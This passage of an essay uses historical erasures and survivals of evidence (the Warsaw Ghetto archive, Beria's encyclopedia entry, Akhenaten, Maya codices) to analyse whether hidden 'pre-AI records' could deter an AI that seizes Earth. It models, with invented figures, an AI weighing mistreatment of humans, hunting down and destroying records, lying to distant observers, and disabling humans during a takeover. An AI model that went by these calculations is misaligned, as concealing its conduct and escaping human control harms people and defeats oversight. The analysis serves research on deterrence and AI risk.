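### Boxes under the Warsaw Ghetto

Some victims in the Warsaw Ghetto deliberately left evidence, whereas most of what the world knew about Katyn came from people who had not meant to leave any. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum started collecting documents in the autumn of 1939, and several dozen people joined him in a group code-named Oyneg Shabes ("Sabbath joy"). They gathered diaries, school essays, ration cards, posters and sweet wrappers, and interviewed refugees from other towns. Once deportations to the Treblinka death camp began in July 1942, most members expected to die, and the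 group began to bury the collection.

They buried ten metal boxes of it in a school cellar in August 1942, two milk cans in February 1943, and a third cache that April, just before the ghetto uprising. German troops then razed the ghetto. Only three members of the group survived the war, and only one of them, its secretary Hersz Wasser, knew where to dig. Rokhl Auerbakh, another survivor, pressed for a search, and in September 1946 searchers found the boxes under the rubble, with water damage. Builders came across the milk cans in December 1950. Nobody has found the third cache.

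The two finds hold about 35,000 pages. Germany had lost the war and the Allies had captured its files, so the finds did not have to overturn an official history. But German leaders had planned to keep the killing out of the record. Heinrich Himmler told SS officers in October 1943 that it was a glorious page in their history that would never be written, and special units were already digging up and burning bodies. Had Germany won, these pages might have been among the few surviving accounts by the people it killed.

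The Oyneg Shabes archive is the closest human parallel to a pre-AI record. It is better in one respect, because it describes the perpetrators' conduct as well as the victims' lives. The group's members kept writing for months after the deportations began, whereas a pre-AI record ends before the AI acts. The group also passed reports on the killings to the Polish underground, which got them to London in 1942. The reports reached people who could still act on them, but they did not stop the deportations.

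The recovery also nearly failed. Secrecy kept the Germans from finding the caches, but if Wasser had died, no one else would have found them either.

### Cut pages and missing kings

Beria, who had proposed the shootings at Katyn, was himself shot in December 1953, six months after his colleagues arrested him. The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had printed a long, admiring article about him in 1950. After his fall, its publishers sent subscribers replacement pages and told them to cut out the old ones with scissors or a razor blade. The new pages covered the Bering Sea and included an unusually long entry on Friedrich Wilhelm von Bergholz, an 18th-century courtier from Holstein.

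Many Soviet owners presumably obeyed, but some libraries abroad kept both sets of pages, and comparing them made the erasure far better known than the article had ever been. The publishers had a list of subscribers but had to rely on them to cut out the old pages. A reviser with the same list could send a machine to every address to do it, without having to explain why.

Akhenaten, who ruled Egypt in the 14th century BC, replaced the old gods with a single one, the sun disc, and built a new capital at Amarna. Later kings restored the old religion and demolished his temples. One later legal text refers to him only as "the enemy", and the list of kings that Seti I had carved at Abydos skips from Akhenaten's father to Horemheb, a general who took the throne about 15 years after Akhenaten's death.

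Later pharaohs left Akhenaten off their lists of kings, but evidence of his reign survived, though nobody had set out to preserve a copy beyond their reach. His empty capital stood in the desert, with inscriptions cut into the cliffs around it. Builders at Karnak packed thousands of carved blocks from his temples inside new gateways, which hid and protected the carvings. Scholars worked out who he was in the 19th century, and in 1887 villagers at Amarna dug up clay tablets with letters from the kings of Babylon and Assyria, which tie his reign to the dates of theirs. Historians could correct the list of kings, but only three thousand years after the deaths of the people it was meant to deceive.

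### The erasures nobody has heard of

In July 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned at least 27 Maya books at Maní in Yucatán, because he thought they contained superstition and lies of the devil. Other priests burned more, and damp destroyed many of the rest. The four Maya books known today deal with astronomy, ritual and the calendar, so any histories the Maya kept on paper are gone, but carved monuments still record the reigns of many earlier kings. Landa also wrote down what he took to be the Maya alphabet, and four centuries later the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov used it to begin deciphering the script.

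Landa wanted to end a religion, not cover up a crime, but his case is useful because the destruction largely worked. Historians know of it mainly because he and other Spaniards wrote about it. If a ruler burned every copy of a book and never mentioned it, historians would have nothing to study.

This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that happened to last. Suppose a share *w* of all attempted erasures fails, and historians hear of all of those. Suppose they also hear of a successful one with probability *h*. Then

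share of known erasures that failed = *w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) *h*)

If 10% of erasures fail, and historians learn of all the failures but only 5% of the successes, then 69% of the cases they know about will be failures. The true percentages are unknown, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't reveal them. Katyn, Amarna and the Warsaw boxes therefore show that records can outlast attempts to erase them, but not how often they do.

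Even the Katyn killings allow a partial check on the bias, because outsiders saw some of the graves and not others. The House committee was right about the Kozelsk prisoners, whose bodies the Germans had dug up. It had only rumours about the men from Ostashkov, and came to believe that Soviet artillery had sunk barges carrying them in the White Sea. They had in fact been shot in a prison in Kalinin and buried at Mednoye. Another 7,305 people, a third of all the dead, came from prisons in western Ukraine and Belarus, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights still described the circumstances of their deaths as unknown.

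### If the ruler has no rivals and never dies

All these records came to light because somebody outside the ruler's control reached them. At Katyn, an invading army reached the graves, and foreign doctors opened them before the NKVD returned. The NKVD then had to build its story around the doctors' findings. If a reviser controlled the whole Earth, no outsider could reach the evidence until an observer arrived from beyond Earth, and the reviser could empty the graves long before then.

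Human rulers also searched badly. The Warsaw Ghetto covered about 3.4 square kilometres. A single machine searching one square metre a second, the speed assumed earlier for a rover on the Moon, would search the whole area in 39 days. Several metres of rubble would slow it down, but a reviser with any reason to suspect that the boxes existed would probably find them all.

Stalin's death alone did not correct the record, since his successors kept up the lie for another 37 years. Later leaders' ability to blame earlier ones mattered more. Gorbachev could blame Beria, whom the Party had already shot as a criminal, and Yeltsin could embarrass Gorbachev. An AI that lasted indefinitely would have no dead predecessor to blame, though it might split into factions, or a later version might disown an earlier one.

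Rulers also needed helpers, who could reveal what they knew. Boris Olshansky, a former Soviet officer, told the House committee that Burdenko had privately admitted that his report was false and that the corpses were four years old. Olshansky had fled to the West and his account is second-hand, but someone in Burdenko's position could at least have made such an admission. An AI that did the killing and wrote the reports itself would have no such helper to reveal the truth.

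Some of the Katyn evidence did not depend on these human limits. The relatives' letters and the German aerial photographs were convincing because their makers could not have known what they would prove. Such evidence would still be convincing against an AI, provided that copies were out of its reach. An AI could also repeat Stalin's mistake over Manchuria by telling somebody a convenient lie before it knew which lie it would need. It would be less likely to repeat the cruder mistakes, such as planting nine late papers instead of thousands and leaving the boots unscuffed.

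Readers' interests affect how they judge evidence, however capable the liar is. Roosevelt rejected good evidence when he needed Stalin's army, and an observer that wanted technology or peace from a reviser could easily do the same. The Polish government in exile took the evidence more seriously because it had to judge what Stalin would do to Poland next, and within days it asked the Red Cross to investigate. An observer wondering whether it will be the AI's next victim is in much the same position. The Poles judged the evidence well but were too weak to use it. Stalin broke off relations over the request, Churchill pressed them to withdraw it, and in 1944 a group of Polish Communists arrived with the Red Army to form the core of a new government.

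## Would such records change how an AI behaves?

The Soviet officers at Katyn knew what foreign doctors had found there, and forged papers to explain it away instead of confessing. An AI that knew of a pre-AI record might also try to explain it away. It might instead tell fewer lies, for fear of being caught, or treat humans better, so that it had less to lie about. Or it might carry on as before and work harder to find and remove the records. That would leave humans no better off, and perhaps worse off if the AI interrogated people about where they had buried them.

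A pre-AI record most directly discourages lying. It can encourage an AI to treat people well only by ruling out some excuses for treating them badly, such as blaming the harm on an earlier plague.

### When a record would deter

Consider an AI that cares only about its own interests. A record gives it reason to hold back from an act if

*p* × *L* > *g*

- *p* is the chance of exposure that the record adds.
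- *L* is what the AI would lose if exposed.
- *g* is what the AI gains from the act, after subtracting what it already expected to lose because of other evidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the record has a 0.1 chance of surviving and being found, and that the finder has a 0.3 chance of believing it and a 0.1 chance of being able and willing to respond. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, and the loss has to be more than 333 times the gain. Even if the record were certain to survive and be found, the loss would have to be more than 33 times the gain. Better vaults alone would therefore have a limited effect, because an AI has little to fear from a reader who doubts the record or is too weak to respond.

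Because *p* is the chance of exposure that the record *adds*, the record's effect depends on how likely exposure already is. Suppose other evidence already gives a 1% chance of exposure. Without any record, a loss of more than 100 times the AI's gain from the act would then deter it. The record lowers that threshold only to 77 times the gain, so it would change the AI's decision only if the loss were between 77 and 100 times the gain.

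The loss may also be far in the future. If the AI values each year 0.1% less than the year before, a loss a thousand years away has to be about 900 times the gain, and one ten thousand years away has to be more than 7 million times the gain. For an AI that values all years equally, the loss would still have to be only 333 times the gain.

Despite these ratios, a record might persuade an AI to spare humans it had already defeated. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that planned to use the whole solar system could leave humans their planet and give up almost nothing. Losing a single trade with another civilisation might easily matter more. But a record would hardly persuade an AI not to take over in the first place, because during the takeover humans might still be able to switch it off. Disabling them would then be worth nearly everything the AI hoped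 for, and nothing it could lose would be 333 times as large.

The AI could also remove the evidence. Suppose it gains 1 unit by mistreating humans, would lose 1,000 if exposed, and loses 3 on average if it leaves the records alone. Searching for them would use 0.1 units.

| Choice | If the search has a 90% chance of success | If the search has a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Treat humans well | 0 | 0 |
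| Mistreat them and ignore the records | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Mistreat them and search for the records | 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.6 |

The AI does best by mistreating humans and looking for the discs if it has the better search, but by behaving well if it has the worse one. Mistreatment becomes the better choice once the search has a 70% chance of success. If the penalty for exposure were ten times larger, that threshold would rise to 97%. A larger penalty therefore helps, but only if the AI can't be nearly certain of finding everything. If it can, the threat of exposure mainly makes it search more.

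### Why an AI might care what strangers think

A 2025 proposal to warn other civilisations about AI was meant to influence AI on Earth as much as anyone listening. The message would warn that a hostile AI might soon control Earth's transmitters, and ask listeners not to run or build anything on instructions from Earth until they had checked who was in charge. It would also ask them to favour an AI that had treated its creators well, and promise that humans would apply the same rule to any AI the listeners made.

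Supporters of the broadcast expect it to influence an AI in two ways. First, if listeners are on their guard, the AI can't expand as quickly, so a takeover is worth less to it and it should accept less risk to attempt one. Second, if treating humans well might earn it a better reception, it has a selfish reason to keep them alive and comfortable. The AI would know about the broadcast from reports in its training data. One supporter compares the broadcast to shouting out of a window that a named man in the room is about to kill you, when he can't be sure whether there are police outside.

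A rule of this kind would be much more useful if it came with a pre-AI record. Listeners would know from the message what to reward, but they could not judge whether the AI had looked after humans without a record of how many there were and how they lived. The warning may also lead listeners to distrust an AI even if humans succeed in making it trustworthy, whereas a record such as a census contains no accusation.

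*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives a broader reason for an AI to be careful. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or group has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, other superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running our world as a simulation. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries do. It could influence places it can't reach by predicting what agents there will do and rewarding or punishing them through things they care about elsewhere. Some of those agents may also come within its reach later.

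An AI that took this seriously would have a selfish reason to follow the norms. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what those norms are. He suggests that the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals, and that how an outcome is reached may matter as well as the outcome itself. An AI with a massacre in its past would have reason to worry on both points.

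But Bostrom's argument offers less support for physical records than it seems to. A host that simulates our world can see everything that happens in it, and a host that predicts the AI's choices doesn't need a disc on the Moon to learn about them. Only physical neighbours who meet the AI and know little about it would need such evidence, and Bostrom thinks it is "arguably not even likely" that the observable universe contains other civilisations. His confidence that a host exists comes mostly from simulators and from hosts in regions too far away ever to visit.

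He also notes that some selfish reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty, so a better-informed agent may lose them. For example, an AI that surveyed the galaxy and found nobody would have less to fear. Supporters of the warning would answer this by sending it very far away. An AI that had to wait for a reply from the Andromeda galaxy before concluding that nobody there was listening would wait five million years.

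### Three objections

Critics of the warning pointed out that sending a signal so far takes enormous power and that nobody knows where to aim it. Supporters replied that the listeners might have receivers the size of a planetary system, and that the AI only has to suspect that somebody heard. This reply is reasonable, but it may also weaken the case for a warning. Humans have been leaking radio signals for a century, so the AI may already suspect this about as strongly as it ever will. A deliberate message or a record would change its behavior only by making that suspicion noticeably stronger.

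Another objection is that the listeners might learn nothing from the warning or the record. Civilisations millions of years older than ours could have placed hidden probes in the solar system long ago, and would then see a takeover as it happened. Supporters answer that more distant or less advanced civilisations may not know about it. Whether the informed ones would tell the others is unknown, since nothing suggests that they share a policy or even talk to each other.

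The objection I find hardest to answer in defence of such records is that an AI's treatment of humans may not show how it would treat an equal. European governments in the nineteenth century negotiated colonial borders in Africa with one another and mostly kept to them, since their rivals could retaliate, while treating the people who lived there brutally. Likewise, an AI might honour every agreement with an equal and still have killed the humans, who could not retaliate. A neighbour of equal strength might believe the record completely and trade with the AI anyway.

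The answer depends on how long the neighbour expects to remain the AI's equal. If one side might pull far ahead within a few centuries, what happened to humans, the AI's last weaker partner, is the best available evidence of what the AI would do then. The humans' fate is mostly irrelevant if the balance is stable, or if the trade is quick and both sides can walk away. An AI that expects to meet only stable equals therefore has little reason to fear a pre-AI record. It has more reason to fear one if a neighbour knows that the AI is growing faster.

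### Observers who could find out anyway

Light that has left Earth is also a kind of record, and no AI can bring it back. In 2126, light that left in 2026 will be passing stars 100 light-years away. To make out features 10 km across from there, an observer would need telescopes spread over nearly 60,000 km and working as one instrument. That is far beyond human engineering, but perhaps not beyond a civilisation that builds around its star. Such a civilisation could watch cities spread and later see whether they went dark. To see something a metre across, its telescopes would have to span almost four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and they would collect hardly any light from the object.

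If observers can reconstruct the past in this way, or from traces in rock and ice, history is transparent to them. An AI that believed this would have good reason to behave well, but the reason would have nothing to do with vaults. If observers can't reconstruct the past and the AI can remove every record, vaults make no difference either. Suppose an observer would learn the truth unaided with probability *x*, and that a record would reach and convince it with probability *s*. If the two are independent,

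added chance of exposure = (1 − *x*) × *s*

These invented figures show how the dilemma works.

| Situation | *x* | *s* | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer can reconstruct nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The AI can remove nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Neither is true | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The record adds more than ten times as much in the last row as in either of the others. The observers who fit that row are fairly modest, such as surviving humans, a young civilisation, or a rival AI from Earth that knows only what was in its training data. The AI whose behaviour the record might change has to be limited too, or at least unable to tell whether it has found every copy.

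The two probabilities are probably not independent. An observer that can find a small disc under a metre of lunar soil is likely to be good at reading other traces too, and so to need the disc less. This narrows the range of observers for whom the disc is useful. A radio signal would be useful to a wider range, because a civilisation that recorded it with an ordinary radio telescope would have the evidence without needing any special skill at archaeology.

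Old light from Earth would also show the broad facts that an archive conveys best, such as the number and size of cities. A telescope could not pick up laws, promises or the reasons people gave for building AI. For an observer with very good telescopes, records of these would therefore be the most useful parts of the archive.

### A firm that can delete its reviews

Strangers who know that the AI could have hidden its past may distrust it whatever it did. Harry Pei, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied this problem in firms. Online sellers sometimes bribe unhappy customers to delete a bad review, or threaten to sue them. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023), a firm deals with a new customer in each period, and the two have these payoffs, with the firm's listed first.

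| | Customer trusts | Customer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1, 1 | −*b*, *x* |
| Low quality | 1 + *b*, −*x* | 0, 0 |

High quality costs the firm *b* more than low quality, whatever the customer does. The customer trusts the firm only if the chance of high quality is at least *x*, which is between 0 and 1 (this *x* is unrelated to the one in the last formula). Some firms are honest and always supply high quality and never erase anything. The others are opportunists, who can supply low quality and then erase that period's entry for a fee *c*, which is less than *b*. Customers see only the entries that remain, not how many the firm erased or how long it has been in business.

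If *b* = 0.5, *x* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and each period's earnings are worth 1% less than the last's, a firm that can't erase records can easily build a good reputation, even if customers start out thinking that only 1% of firms are honest. Each time the firm supplies high quality to a customer who doubted it, later customers become at least 1.67 times as confident that it is honest. After nine such sales their confidence is about 99%, so the firm never has to win over more than about nine doubters. A formula in the revised version, *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), implies that the firm's average payoff is at least 0.87, close to the 1 it would get from customers who trusted it completely.

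This fails when firms can erase their records. An opportunist with a short, spotless record may have been cheating and erasing for years, but it looks the same as a young honest firm. Customers can judge honesty only by the length of the good record. The longer firms last, the less customers learn from each extra entry, because so many short records belong to old opportunists. A firm then needs a very long record before anyone fully trusts it. But an opportunist has no reason to keep paying for high quality unless every new entry noticeably improves its prospects, and those prospects can improve noticeably only a limited number of times before they reach their maximum.

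If firms last long enough, these two requirements contradict each other, and opportunists do best to give themselves away at the start, at least some of the time. They supply low quality and don't bother to erase it. Customers never trust them again, so their average payoff is at most

(1 − *δ*) × *c* ÷ *δ*

where *δ* is the value of the next period's earnings relative to this period's, allowing for the chance that the firm closes. With the figures above, that is about 0.001. It is 0.001 even if 99% of firms are honest. An honest firm with the same costs earns no more than this, because otherwise opportunists would copy it. Customers lose very little compared with a world in which they could tell the two kinds of firm apart, so nearly all the damage falls on the firms.

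An honest firm could promise never to erase anything, but Pei shows that the promise is worth very little if customers have even a slight doubt that it will be kept. In the 2023 version, honest firms can also commit to a rule for showing only part of their record, such as half the entries. Under any such rule, an opportunist can get no more than the most it could get if all firms showed nothing, and the same limit applies to an honest firm with the same costs. That limit is close to zero unless customers initially thought honest firms were common.

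The result holds only if a firm's expected lifespan is very long compared with its patience. If firms are extremely patient and most of them are honest, some outcomes give a good return to reputation. An AI might well be that patient. Customers also don't know how old a firm is, whereas an observer might estimate an AI's age from how far it had spread, and then wonder why its record was so short. And an AI has only one history with humanity, unlike a firm, which keeps meeting new customers.

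On the other hand, the firm in Pei's paper can only delete records, whereas in the takeover scenario an AI could also invent a favorable history for itself. Pei notes that an opportunist who could cheaply turn bad entries into good ones would never supply high quality.

The main result still holds after revision, and Pei (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. A companion paper, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2025), extends the idea to large communities in which everyone has a record and meets a new partner each time. It finds that very long-lived members almost never cooperate if they can erase entries. Someone who can always erase the latest entry can never end up worse off than before, so others can't punish them for cheating. Others can only reward good behaviour with better prospects, and they soon have none left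 to offer.

The published version also considers members who can add false entries but can't remove true ones. This too destroys cooperation if actions are sometimes recorded wrongly. But if every action is recorded accurately, full cooperation is possible under a simple rule: cooperate unless either member's record contains a betrayal. Adding false good deeds doesn't help a member whose betrayal is still on record. This suggests that one true, trusted entry in a pre-AI record that the AI can't alter could matter more than many flattering entries in the AI's own archives.

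### Why a well-behaved AI might want a record it can't erase

Suppose an AI took control of Earth and looked after humans very well, perhaps curing most diseases and leaving people free to run their own affairs. If it later met strangers and told them this, they would have little reason to believe it, because an AI that had killed everyone and rewritten the archives would tell the same story. The well-behaved AI is worse off because the bad one can lie, as the honest firm is in Pei's model. An AI that foresaw this might want records that it could not alter, and want them made early, since it could not create such evidence afterwards.

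This is an inference from a model of shops and reviews, so it deserves some caution. The AI might not care about strangers, or might expect to be strong enough to ignore their doubts. It might also dislike the risk, because a record it can't erase will preserve its mistakes as well as its kindness. But the argument suggests that a pre-AI record isn't purely a trap. An AI that intends to behave well would lose nothing by leaving the record alone and might gain from doing so.

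A pre-AI record would give the AI a baseline for claims about what it had improved. Nearly five million children under the age of five still die every year. If the AI says that it ended those deaths, an independent record would show the strangers how many there used to be. To confirm that the deaths stopped, they would also need evidence from after the takeover, kept by somebody other than the AI. Healthy humans who could speak to the strangers in private would be better evidence than any archive, though the strangers would have to consider whether the AI had raised them to say the right things. The strangers could use the pre-AI record to check what those people believed about their own past.

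### What silence would mean

An AI under suspicion could refuse to discuss its past. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this may not help. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it with an unforgeable certificate. If no seller shows a certificate, buyers assume the average, 50, so a seller with quality 90 does better by showing one. Once all the sellers above 50 have shown theirs, buyers assume that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with the worst goods have any reason to stay silent, and buyers assume that any silent seller's goods are the worst.

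The argument needs buyers to know that every seller has a certificate. Pei (2024), in a draft of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, points out that it fails in models where they don't know what evidence the seller holds. A seller with bad news can then pretend to have none. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out a case in between, in which each seller has a certificate with probability *q*. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, buyers should value a silent seller at

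100 × √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Chance that the seller has evidence | What buyers assume about a silent seller |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

A seller can stay silent fairly safely if they might plausibly have no evidence to show. Silence does serious damage only when buyers are almost sure that the evidence exists.

A pre-AI record can make observers more sure about whether an AI has tampered with history. If the record lists the world's archives with a fingerprint for each, the AI can't get away with denying that they existed or handing over forgeries. It could still claim that they were lost, but observers would be very suspicious if it had lost every ledger, census and parish register on the list.

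None of this applies to the AI's own conduct. Its logs from after the takeover have no independent fingerprint, so it can write whatever it likes in them and never needs to stay silent. Grossman's and Milgrom's result can therefore give an AI an incentive to tell the truth about what humans were like, but not about what it did to them.

### Known to exist, but not where

A disc can't deter the AI if the AI doesn't know it exists, but if its coordinates are published, the AI could destroy it. A compromise is to announce that hidden copies exist without saying where they are.

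People who have hidden nothing could make the same announcement, so the AI would want to check. It would have the factory's order books and the hiders' card payments and phone locations, and it could question anyone involved. If one organisation had hidden fifty discs, the AI could probably trace most of them. It would also find out if the organisation had been bluffing. So the announcement has to be true, and the hiders have to leave as few traces as possible.

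Handing out many small discs to people who never report back would be better. Suppose 10,000 volunteers each hide one, with no list of the places, and the AI has an independent 99% chance of finding each disc. It would miss about 100. If each of those had a one in a thousand chance of reaching an honest observer, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%, the figure in the first example above. The AI could read all about the scheme and still not know which discs it had missed. If the factory's total was public, the AI would know roughly how many were left, so that total might be the most effective thing to publish.

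The chances would not be independent, since an AI that sieved all the soil in a country would find every disc there, so the volunteers would have to choose very different places. They would also have to leave their phones at home, and many would forget.

The contents raise a similar problem. If the AI knows exactly what the discs contain, it can design a lie that fits them, just as the Soviet commission's witness produced a name that matched the published list of the dead. If it doesn't know, it has to avoid lying about anything a disc might cover. But keeping the contents secret would stop the public from checking them. One solution is to publish a very large archive and put a different random selection from it on each disc. The public could check all the material, and the AI would know what the discs might contain but not which parts had survived.

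The AI could respond with decoys or by waiting. If keeping humans alive required few resources, the AI might treat them decently while it searched, then decide what to do with them once it was confident that it had found everything. That would be much better for the humans than nothing, and it would give them a strong interest in the search failing.
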